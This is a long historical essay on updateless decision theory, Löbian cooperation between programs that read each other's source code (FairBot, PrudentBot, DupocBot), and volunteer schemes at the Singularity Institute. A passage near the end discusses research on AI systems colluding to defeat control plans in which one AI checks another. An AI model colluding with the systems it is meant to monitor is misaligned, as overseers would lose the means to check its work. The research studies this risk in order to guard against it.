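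Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and a string, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output, Y. Dai treats the world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The algorithm looks for the places where the world runs S on input X and works out how the rest of the world would go if the output were Y. It also looks for other computations that must give the same answer as S. A good prediction of S is one of these, so S can account for its effect on the prediction even though the predictor has already finished.

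Dai wrote the mugging as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. (He also swapped the sides of the coin, but the figures here follow Nesov's version.) If the AI pays on tails, it has $0 after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way, so the difference is again $4,950.

Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect either. Dai required only that choosing to pay make Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment. If it raises that probability by d, the expected gain is 0.5 × d × $10,000 and the expected cost is 0.5 × $100, so the AI should pay whenever d is more than one percentage point.

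Dai showed that an agent using updateless decision theory usually takes evidence into account. Suppose an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the AI must give the probability of red, with a score that rewards accuracy. The AI looks for the rule that turns past draws into predictions with the best average score. That rule is to divide the number of red balls left by the total left, which gives 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Ordinary updating gives the same answers. The two methods differ when an agent's choice after one observation affects what happens in a world where it observed something else.

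Six days later Yudkowsky listed the main ideas of his own theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, partly in response to Dai's complaint that he hadn't explained it sooner. Under TDT, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of an abstract computation, wherever that computation runs. This is very close to Dai's approach, but a TDT agent still updates on what it sees before it chooses, so it refuses to pay Omega, at least as the problem is usually modelled. Dai's post never used the word "updateless". The name came from the forum discussion, where one participant credited Yudkowsky with suggesting it.

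Dai left the formula rather brief. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote it out in full. An agent of the original kind, which Dai later named UDT1, needs:

- a list of world programs that it cares about;
- a utility function U, which gives a value U(E) to every combination E of ways those programs might run;
- a "mathematical intuition" M, where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs run as in E if the agent answers input X with output Y.

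On receiving X, the agent calculates for every possible output

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over all E,

and gives the output with the highest result. It never deletes a world from the list because of what it has seen. The input only tells the agent which of its possible choices it is now making.

UDT depends heavily on M, but neither Dai nor McAllister says how to build it. The agent has to estimate what would follow mathematically from a choice it may not make. Dai called this an open problem in 2009, and LessWrong's reference page, *Updateless Decision Theory*, still describes it as unsolved. So UDT specifies what a good decision would be, but it isn't a program that anyone can run on a realistic problem.

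### The repair of 2010

Dai found a flaw in the theory in February 2010. In his example, Omega has copied you and given each copy a number, 1 or 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

This is easy for people who can agree on a plan in advance, but not for UDT1. Copy 1 has to work out what its choice of A implies about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options look worthless. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then A and B look equally good, and copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

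Dai's repair, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first. The agent compares complete policies, looks up what the best one prescribes for the input it actually received, and does that. With two inputs and two outputs there are four policies:

| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | B | B | $0 |
| 3 | A | B | $10 |
| 4 | B | A | $10 |

Policies 3 and 4 tie for best. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way. If they choose policy 3, copy 1 answers A, copy 2 answers B, and each gets $10.

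In McAllister's notation, the mathematical intuition now takes a whole policy f in place of a single input and output:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over all E.

The agent finds the policy f* with the highest value and answers any input X with f*(X). It can find f* once, before receiving any input, and remember it. The drawback is the number of policies. With two possible outputs, each additional possible input doubles that number, so 20 inputs give more than a million policies.

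Some forum members didn't think UDT1 was broken. It leaves its mathematical intuition unspecified, so a designer could supply one that leads copy 1 to A and copy 2 to B. A critic called this cheating, because the designer would have solved the problem first and then built the answer into the machine. The critic had the better case, since a decision theory should find the answer itself.

The same fault can appear when the two answers should match. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent sees one side of a coin and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently on seeing the other side. UDT1 may take the $10 if its prior beliefs lead it to expect that it would have done so on seeing the other side. UDT1.1 compares the policies and always takes the $20.

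Dai had come close to the repair in the comments on his 2009 post, where he suggested that an AI should do what its creator would want, as if the creator had had time to write an enormous table, in effect a policy, listing the best output for every input. He says he had assumed that agents choosing one output at a time would end up with the best policy anyway, until the example of the two copies changed his mind.

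The repair works for agents with the same code and the same preferences. Agents with different preferences have no single policy that is best for all of them, so others on the forum studied cooperation by proof.

### Is it rational to pay?

The main objection to UDT is that paying Omega $100 is irrational once you know the coin landed tails, because you gain nothing by it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same kind of argument in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2017. He considers a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, so you can see whether the million is there before you choose. Schwarz says you should take both boxes, because you are certain to be $1,000 better off than if you took one. He agrees that people who take one box nearly always get a million,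 while most of those who take both get $1,000. But he doesn't think this makes one-boxers rational, because people who are rewarded for being irrational are still irrational.

Supporters of UDT reply that an agent shouldn't need a contract to do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do. LessWrong's page gives the example of Alice, who warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. If he steals something small anyway, carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off, so a causal decision theorist would let it go. But if Bob can tell that Alice would let it go, he has no reason not to steal. If he rarely steals from people who carry out their threats, Alice does better overall by being one of them.

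The two sides agree about the payoffs but disagree about whether to judge the policy before the toss or the act after it. Greene points out in *Rationality and Success* (2013) that standard decision theory requires agents to privilege the moment of decision. Defenders of UDT can fairly ask for an argument for this assumption. The obvious one is that you know more after the toss, and ignoring what you know is usually foolish.

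How far UDT avoids the objection depends on what the agent cares about. Dai's AI has a utility function that covers both results of the toss, so it still cares about heads after seeing tails. For an agent like that, paying is right. A forum member asked what would be wrong with caring only about what actually happens, as a person might. That preference is consistent, and the expected gain of $4,950 doesn't show that it is a mistake.

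The case for paying is much stronger for someone designing a machine, because the programmer writes the code before Omega tosses the coin, and code that pays earns $4,950 more on average than code that refuses. An AI that could rewrite itself would have the same reason to change its own code in advance, and it would be safer to build one that didn't need to. Some agents would pay even on ordinary grounds, because Omega may predict you by simulating you, and if you can't rule out that you are the simulation, your payment may win the real you $10,000.

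Philosophers haven't adopted UDT. Causal and evidential decision theory are still the most common theories, although David Gauthier argued for choosing whole policies in 1994 and Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. UDT's supporters aren't satisfied with it either. Dai argued in a September 2023 post that it makes decision theory "more puzzling than ever", and LessWrong members were still posting work on it in 2026.

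### What Dai did alone, and what he got from the forum

In the discussion under *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, a reader asked Dai how he got to UDT and what Yudkowsky had missed. Dai answered that he turned to decision theory by himself after failing to find a satisfactory account of anthropic reasoning, and saw that an agent that never updates can avoid the problem altogether. He remembers Finney as the only person who seriously tried to understand this idea. He credited Yudkowsky with the hint that cooperating in a one-off prisoner's dilemma can be rational. That hint and Nesov's mugging, which seemed to fit his old idea, led him to look for one simple rule that would solve every problem known at the time.

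This recollection came long afterwards, but the dated messages support it. Dai's 2001 oracle already chose for all its copies at once, without assigning probabilities to which copy it was. LessWrong's page describes UDT as something like a guess at Yudkowsky's unpublished theory. That explains why Dai wrote the post when he did, but it gives him too little credit, because he had been working on the central idea for eight years. He hadn't managed on his own to question the standard view of the prisoner's dilemma, and his theory stayed complicated until someone else did. He seems to have found the flaw in UDT1 without help.

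Other forum members made the theory easier to learn. AlephNeil, a newcomer who kept seeing the name, wrote *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* in May 2010 because he thought remarks about AI were obscuring a simple piece of mathematics. He reduced the theory to choosing the strategy with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities you had before you observed anything. That November, Vladimir Slepnev's *another attempt to explain udt* went back to the theory's origin and explained that an agent can act as if there were no fact about which of its copies it is. McAllister's formal note followed in 2011. By November 2014, MIRI's guide for new researchers linked to Dai's original post.

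## Cooperation by proof: from forum post to joint paper

Updateless decision theory does little to help two AI systems cooperate when different people have built them for different purposes, although those are the systems with a reason to betray each other. In 2010, Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, found a way for such programs to cooperate. Three and a half years later, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) published his theorem in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, along with a good deal of their own work that built on it.

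### Programs that read each other's code

The setting is a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such games at Carnegie Mellon University, described a simple version to Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Each player either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. If both give, each gets $3, and if both take, each gets $1. If only one gives, the taker gets $4 and the giver gets nothing. Taking always pays $1 more than giving, so two selfish players both take.

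Now suppose each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. Moshe Tennenholtz, who studied this game in 2004, called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by changing only their own program.

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 had independently found a program that cooperates in this game. The program, later named CliqueBot, compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. A standard trick called quining lets a program refer to its own text. Two CliqueBots earn $3 each, and neither player gains by switching to another program, because CliqueBot would defect against it and leave it with at most $1.

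But this cooperation fails if the two programs differ by even one space. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard's and McAfee's programs would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee defined his in the language of recursion theory. A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to think of them all in advance. A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy what it does, but this fails when two such programs meet, since each has to finish simulating the other before it can answer.

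### Slepnev's two puzzles

Yudkowsky had informally proposed a strategy of cooperating only with players whose cooperation depends on your own. Forum members knew how to make this work for programs that were exact copies of each other. Slepnev wanted it to work for programs as different as a human-made AI and an alien one, and he set readers two puzzles in *AI cooperation in practice*.

In the first, a program A has access to its own source code and checks every proof up to some enormous length. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that A returns 1, and 0 otherwise. The question is which value it returns. In the second, programs A and B each have access to both source codes. Each returns 1, meaning "cooperate", if it finds a proof that A and B return the same value, and 0 otherwise. They may use different proof systems and length limits.

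Slepnev thought that every program here returns 1. He warned readers that he had "only studied the subject for the last four days" and that his proof was probably wrong or incomplete. He had a mathematics degree, which he mentions in his 2024 post *I'm open for projects (sort of)*, so the subject new to him was mathematical logic.

His argument closely follows the proof of Löb's theorem, which M. H. Löb published in 1955 to answer Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability. The theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so PA can express claims about what a program does and what PA itself proves. The notation □P means "PA proves P". Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □P → P (if P is provable, then P), PA also proves P.

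By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □P → P only if it can prove P, even though □P → P means only that P is true if PA proves it. If P is "0 = 1", for example, □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. PA can't prove this unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem takes four steps:

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if PA proves L, then P". A result called the diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists.
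2. Suppose PA proves L. Then it proves "if PA proves L, then P". It also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. Together these give a proof of P.
3. PA can carry out step 2 itself, so it proves "if PA proves L, then PA proves P". By assumption it also proves □P → P. It therefore proves "if PA proves L, then P".
4. But that is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L. It can prove that it has done so, and then P follows from step 3.

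For the first puzzle, let P be "A returns 1". If P has a proof, A finds it and returns 1, so □P → P follows from A's code. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, and A returns 1. For the second puzzle, let P be "A and B return the same value". If P has a proof, both programs find one and return 1, which makes P true. By Löb's theorem, P is again provable, and the programs cooperate. This version leaves out the limits on proof length, which caused most of the technical difficulty.

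### What the commenters checked

Wei Dai went through Slepnev's proof from the beginning and asked whether the proofs it relied on would fit under the search limit. Slepnev admitted he had only a very rough argument that they would. Dai then got stuck on the first step and asked how to turn the diagonal lemma's sentence into code. Slepnev had assumed that quining and the diagonal lemma were the same. Another commenter explained the difference and concluded that Slepnev's way of building the sentence worked anyway.

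Another objection was that the self-referential code would take far more steps to run than the limit allowed. Slepnev answered that the limit only had to cover the length of the statement, not the code's running time.

Many of the other objections came from confusing truth with provability. One reader reasoned that if A found no proof, B couldn't return 1 either, so both would return 0 and their answers would match. He suggested adding a line that would make A return 1 in that case. Slepnev replied that A would then always return 1, so anyone could exploit it. The reader had also assumed that B's proof checker was reliable, which A cannot prove.

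The same distinction explains why A defects against a program that always defects. Someone who trusts A's proof checker can see at once that it will never find a proof that the answers match. A can't prove that its own checker is reliable, so it has to search to the end before defecting.

One participant complained that forum voters were giving uninformed criticisms more points than the accurate replies to them, though readers later mostly corrected this. Slepnev copied his proofs to the forum's wiki at Vladimir Nesov's request and thanked the people who had checked them.

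Nobody thought the programs were practical. Slepnev guessed that the necessary proof would be about 10,000 symbols long. A commenter estimated that a home computer could search through all proofs up to a length of about 50, and a computer the size of the universe up to about 500.

### FairBot

Forum members kept working on the idea. In February 2012, Nisan recast such programs as statements of arithmetic in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, and Slepnev commented that part of the argument shouldn't need Löb's theorem. Slepnev also wrote an unpublished paper, "Self-referential algorithms for cooperation in one-shot games", which LaVictoire and colleagues cite as a 2012 draft.

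FairBot, the best-known program in this family, cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. Slepnev's 2010 programs differed slightly in that they looked for a proof that the two answers match.

As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues therefore call FairBot unexploitable. The outcome is less obvious when FairBot plays against itself. It is consistent for both copies to cooperate because each can prove that the other will, but it seems just as consistent for both to find no proof and defect.

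By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate with each other. The proof below works even if their source code differs. A stands for "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B for "the second cooperates with the first".

| PA proves | In words |
|---|---|
| (□A → B) and (□B → A) | If there is a proof that one FairBot cooperates, the other finds it and cooperates. This is how the programs work. |
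| (□A and □B) → (A and B) | So if there are proofs that each of them cooperates, both do. |
| □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof that both cooperate contains a proof for each one. |
| □(A and B) → (A and B) | Putting the last two lines together, if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do. |
| A and B | By Löb's theorem, both cooperate. |

The last line is provable in PA, so each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and each earns $3. Neither player can do better by switching programs, because a program that defects against FairBot earns only $1.

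The argument works however the programs are written, so a FairBot in BASIC cooperates with one defined in recursion theory. The two can even use proof systems that contradict each other, as long as both systems can prove everything in some shared system strong enough for Löb's argument.

The outcome depends on what FairBot tries to prove. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are just labels in the logic. Swapping them gives a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two of these programs defect against each other for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate. Filan compared this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, where you have to pick the good one.

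### The unconditional cooperator

CooperateBot cooperates with everyone. FairBot easily proves this and cooperates too, earning $3 when it could have had $4 at no risk.

Barasz and colleagues don't give FairBot credit for declining to exploit CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. They give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect people. The virus could have mutated and put this person in hospital, with a small chance of starting a full outbreak there, but it didn't. With suitable payoffs, the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks the person should return the favor by spreading it to their friends. The payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about, so someone who really cared about the other side's welfare wouldn't be in a prisoner's dilemma.

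PrudentBot avoids the waste with a second test. It cooperates with an opponent only if

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this stronger system to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but the added axiom is needed to prove that PA doesn't also prove the opposite.

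CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, and so does PrudentBot itself, which leaves only the first test, and Löb's theorem then leads both sides to cooperate just as it does for two FairBots. With the payoffs above, the three programs earn:

| Opponent | CliqueBot earns | FairBot earns | PrudentBot earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | $4 | $3 | $4 |
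| DefectBot | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| CliqueBot | $3 | $1 | $1 |
| FairBot | $1 | $3 | $3 |
| PrudentBot | $1 | $3 | $3 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third party. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program of this kind checks only how the opponent treats the program itself, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. If PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates back. The program therefore cannot use PA proofs about how its opponent treats it to distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

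No program does best against every opponent, because somebody can always write an opponent that punishes good play. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. TrollBot is an unlikely opponent, but a reader of the paper's preprint found a more natural difficulty. Suppose an opponent at level 1 does to you whatever you would do to CooperateBot, an opponent at level 2 does whatever you would do to level 1, and so on. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, and so does every level above it. A program that gave up $1 by cooperating with CooperateBot could earn $3 at every later level, where PrudentBot earns $1.

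### The workshop and the paper

In April 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held a workshop in Berkeley, one of a series that also helped it recruit staff. In June Patrick LaVictoire announced the preprint on LessWrong as one of three projects from the workshop, and traced the work to the forum's discussions of decision theory, including UDT. His co-authors were Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. On the shorter 2014 workshop version, only Fallenstein and Yudkowsky gave the institute as their affiliation. Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, Herreshoff at Google, LaVictoire at the company Quixey and Barasz at Nilcons in Switzerland.

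They called programs like FairBot and PrudentBot "modal agents", because provability logic, a branch of modal logic, can describe everything these programs do. Barasz and Herreshoff wrote a computer program that works out what happens when two reasonably simple modal agents meet, and used it to check the paper's results. It also helped the group find PrudentBot. LaVictoire's best earlier attempt, an agent called Masquerade, didn't cooperate with the original FairBot, and he says the group found nothing better until they had the computer program.

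The underlying method doesn't search for proofs. It works through a series of levels, starting from 0, and treats "PA proves P" as true at a given level if P is true at all the lower ones. There is nothing below level 0, so every claim of provability is true there, and FairBot cooperates with anyone. An agent's real move is the one it settles on as the levels rise. In this table C means cooperate and D means defect:

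| Agent and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | All later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

PrudentBot's second test ignores level 0 because of the extra axiom in PA+1. If the test used plain PA, FairBot would fail it, because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0. PrudentBot would then defect against FairBot from level 1 onwards, and FairBot would start defecting at level 2.

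Slepnev is not among the authors. Barasz and colleagues write in a footnote that he proved the result about two FairBots in an unpublished draft, and that they reproduce the proof with his permission. They credit him again just before the theorem and list the draft in their references. The acknowledgements also list him, Dai, Nesov and Bill Hibbard among 15 people who commented on drafts and partial results.

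A careful reader can therefore find out who proved the central theorem, but people discussing the result haven't always given the right credit. When Oesterheld talked to Filan, he attributed the proof-based approach to the 2014 papers and wondered how anyone had thought of using Löb's theorem, which he considers fairly obscure. Filan guessed that people were already thinking about it because of a different problem, whether an AI can trust its successors. Slepnev's post suggests that he came to the theorem more directly. He was trying to make Yudkowsky's strategy precise, and within four days of studying logic he found the theorem he needed.

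Barasz and colleagues ask whether rational agents will cooperate in practice and answer "In a word, no, not yet", because real agents can't count on a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and the calculations could be impossibly long. Hobbyists who tried the game mostly used cruder methods. Oesterheld recalls a LessWrong tournament from around 2014 in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code. He thinks the winner included those words and defected anyway.

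### Programs with limited time

No one could run FairBot as defined above, because when no proof exists, it would in general search forever. A real program has to stop at some maximum proof length, k. Slepnev's 2010 programs had such a limit, so his rough argument was about the harder case. Barasz and colleagues dropped the limit to simplify the mathematics, and said that all their theorems would also hold for bounded programs with the right settings. They based this on versions of Löb's theorem that logicians already knew for proofs of limited length, but left interested readers to construct the bounded programs.

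Andrew Critch, a researcher at the institute who had commented on the 2014 paper, supplied an important part of what was missing. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), he proved a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that two bounded FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. This is surprising because each program has to find a proof shorter than k about a search through all proofs up to length k. Such a proof is possible because it can describe the search without carrying it out, and even a huge k takes few digits to write down. Slepnev had made much the same point when he told his critics that only the length of the statement mattered. The two programs don't need to have the same limit. The result appeared in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), nine years after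 the forum post.

### Research since then

In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell named the field "open-source game theory". They also renamed the bounded version of FairBot "DupocBot", for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Forum members have continued to contribute. *Modal fixpoint cooperation without Löb's theorem*, a LessWrong post from February 2023, replaces Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor. One participant in the discussion disliked the older proof because its agents cooperate for reasons other than seeing that mutual cooperation is possible and choosing it.

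Oesterheld has developed an alternative based on simulation. His program cooperates with some small probability without looking at its opponent, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the result, so the chain of simulations almost certainly ends. He likes the proof-based approach but doubts that people can prove much about the programs they use in practice.

Language model researchers have also studied these games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests the models in games played by programs that read each other's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation in an appendix.

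*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) put the theory of bounded programs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A separate project by Berns had already done this for the unbounded agents of 2014. Duclaux and colleagues confirmed that two DupocBots cooperate when k is large, refuted one of Critch, Dennis and Russell's examples, and solved several of their open problems.

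One of those problems was what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The short solution uses the fact that CupodBot is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, swapping the two words in any proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect, while CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing.

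In Slepnev's work and the 2014 paper, cooperation between programs was the goal. Duclaux and colleagues are more worried about it, because some plans for controlling advanced AI rely on one system to check or argue against another, and these plans fail if the systems collude. Duclaux's group also studied programs that have only partial information about their opponents. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other, which suggests that developers should control how much AI systems know about the systems they are meant to check.

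## Volunteers, visiting fellows and unsalaried associates at the Singularity Institute

Dai and Slepnev chose their own problems and reported to nobody. The Singularity Institute set up three schemes to organise unpaid work.

| Scheme | Began | What the institute asked for | What it gave in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task volunteers | 2002 | Proofreading, translation, web design, publicity | Thanks, and later points on a website |
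| Visiting fellows | 2009 | One to three months in its house, working on its projects | Room, board and airfare for those who needed it |
| Research associates | 2011 | Research on Friendly AI, done elsewhere | Its name, and some travel to conferences |

The Singularity Institute employed its "research fellows" on salary, unlike its visiting fellows, and paid its "remote researchers" by the hour.

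### Task volunteers

Christian Rovner became the institute's volunteer coordinator in September 2002, according to Timelines. In *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004), the first issue of a bulletin for supporters, the new executive director, Tyler Emerson, thanked nine volunteers by name for their work in March and April. He singled out Rovner, who was still one of the most active helpers, for making progress in each of eight weeks. Volunteers met in a chat room every Sunday evening to plan what to do next.

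The institute could hardly have paid them. Its donors gave $8,600 in single gifts over those two months, plus $280 in monthly pledges, and Emerson was trying to raise $10,000 towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. Emerson most urgently needed help with 3 Laws Unsafe, a website about the weaknesses of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which had to be ready before the film *I, Robot* opened on 16 July. He wanted designers, writers and people who could improve the site's search ranking.

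Emerson was also looking for programmers. The institute still planned to build the first general AI itself, and the team had two people, including Yudkowsky. Emerson thought good enough volunteers might be able to start immediately, and he sent them to a page of requirements called "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer".

That page discouraged people for years, and several of them complained about it in the discussion under Salamon's 2009 appeal, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. One remembered reading for several pages that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, and then learning that the team would probably work in Java, an ordinary commercial language. Another had thought the institute could only use programmers and donors. Yudkowsky replied that the requirements were for the final programming team, not for people who wanted to help in other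 ways.

By 2010 the institute was asking much less of volunteers. Its appeal that year, now titled *MIRI Call for Volunteers*, was aimed partly at students with no money to give and people who couldn't take time off to become visiting fellows. Volunteers could proofread, translate web pages, make videos, write for LessWrong, host a meetup or hold monthly dinner parties to win new supporters. They needed only basic English, but they had to finish tasks reliably with little supervision and give warning if they would miss a deadline.

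Volunteers could expect little in return. A reader who asked whether helping at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, would earn free entry was told "possibly", but not to expect to see many of the talks.

Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an unpaid visiting fellow in April 2011 and joined the staff as a researcher that summer. Posting as lukeprog, he asked people in *call for personal volunteers* to email him if they wanted to take on some of his tasks. One reader warned that this would put off people who might happily do a particular job but would be afraid of wasting his time by writing before they knew what the jobs were.

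Muehlhauser replied that the most useful thing anyone could send him was a login for a university library, so he could read papers behind paywalls. An earlier helper had lent him one, but it expired after the helper graduated. A reader gave him another.

Muehlhauser then published the whole list of tasks in *Useful Things Volunteers Can Do Right Now*. He explained that assigning tasks by email had taken too much time because the odds that a volunteer would do what they had agreed to do were "very low". Yudkowsky had predicted this. Muehlhauser gave no figures and had been handing out tasks for only a few months, but he had good reason to hope that assigning them this way would work.

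The replies suggest which tasks suited volunteers. Muehlhauser wanted a free tool for backing up his online documents. A reader described three, and Muehlhauser got one of them working. Two readers agreed to translate the institute's list of frequently asked questions into German, and a professional translator offered to translate it into Spanish. A commercial translation would have cost about $1,200. But nobody in the discussion offered to find out how much the American government had spent on machine ethics, or to start a list of past predictions about AI. Those jobs could take weeks, and a volunteer might never know whether the result was useful.

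People also did work to learn new skills. When the institute wanted its papers converted to LaTeX, a typesetting system that scientists use, a commenter under *New SI publications design* said they had formatted Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory the year before to learn LaTeX.

Around September 2012 the institute moved its volunteers to Youtopia, a website that recorded their hours and awarded points. The next year it was using the site to recruit proofreaders, who could check single pages of a paper for grammar, spelling and confusing passages. This was a sensible answer to Muehlhauser's problem, because the pages a volunteer finished were useful even if the volunteer then quit. The institute called proofreading the biggest bottleneck in its publishing, and the papers in the queue included two by Bill Hibbard that had already been peer reviewed for a 2012 conference.

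### Alexander Kruel's interviews

One item on Muehlhauser's list, unlike the others, had been started by a volunteer. Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, was emailing scientists to ask what they thought about the risks of AI, and Muehlhauser wanted others to help Kruel reach more scientists. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates the interviews to between 2011 and 2013.

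LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 people who answered. They include Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research; Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Kruel, the interviewer, also wrote to people in other fields, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman.

In his standard email, Kruel told them that he was not a journalist, had no academic position and was conducting an informal interview for a community blog. He listed the people who had already replied and asked for permission to publish the answers. The final version had six questions:

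1. By what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, if no catastrophe halts progress?
2. How much harder would it then be to build an AI that is substantially better than humans at those things?
3. Will AI ever overwhelmingly outperform humans at academic research?
4. How likely is an AI of about professional human ability to modify itself into a vastly superhuman one within hours, days or five years?
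5. How important is it to study the risks of such an AI before trying to build one?
6. If someone creates an AI that can modify itself and is "not provably non-dangerous", how likely is it to cause human extinction within 100 years?

Asking for three dates was a good idea, since a single date doesn't show how unsure someone is. The last question also separates how dangerous such an AI would be from when it might arrive, which people often confuse. An expert who thinks it is centuries away can still say how dangerous it would be. But the wording is hard to follow, and the condition covered practically every advanced AI anyone might build, since nobody knew how to prove one safe.

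Some forum members thought the questions did harm. Someone editing LessWrong's page about the series called the series "unreflective" and "poorly thought-out", and accused Kruel of taking no care to avoid questions that would make experts scorn the subject. In a later edit, someone pointed out that the forum had discussed the project before it began and that members could have suggested improvements at any time.

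At least two of the experts seem to have been fairly relaxed about the danger. IIIM's *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* says that John Laird and Kristinn Thórisson saw limits to what AI could do, and that their replies helped to dispel misconceptions about it. IIIM is Thórisson's research institute in Iceland, so it was in a good position to know what he meant, but it was also publicising his interview.

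The series is better evidence of individual views than of the field's views. Kruel chose whom to write to, and the published list doesn't show how many people didn't reply. Scientists who found the subject silly may have been less likely to answer. Even so, Kruel, who had no credentials, got 36 people to put their views on record at no cost to the institute. The institute later did something similar with its own staff, publishing 75 conversations in 2013 and 2014 by Timelines' count, before deciding that interviews with experts were bringing diminishing returns.

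### Fifteen people in a house

The visiting fellows programme grew out of an internship scheme that began in 2008. In spring 2009 the institute posted *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* on LessWrong. Members were not supposed to discuss AI there until after April, but the post got an exemption because summer was close. Applicants had to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and Salamon screened them informally by email. The institute said it would consider promising young people but mostly wanted older ones with "actual past success".

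A reader replied that his first attempt to volunteer for Yudkowsky had ended badly, for personal and external reasons. He hadn't tried again, mostly because he didn't understand the institute's short-term goals.

That summer 15 LessWrong members shared a big house in Santa Clara, south of San Francisco. One, a Swedish software developer, spent five weeks of his holiday there. He worked on the Summit's website and a forecasting tool, helped Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton with papers, read a great deal and argued about decision theory. He had worried that he wouldn't be talented enough. By December he was back in the house and had apparently found a programming job nearby, partly to earn money to donate. Another participant returned as a volunteer to write academic papers.

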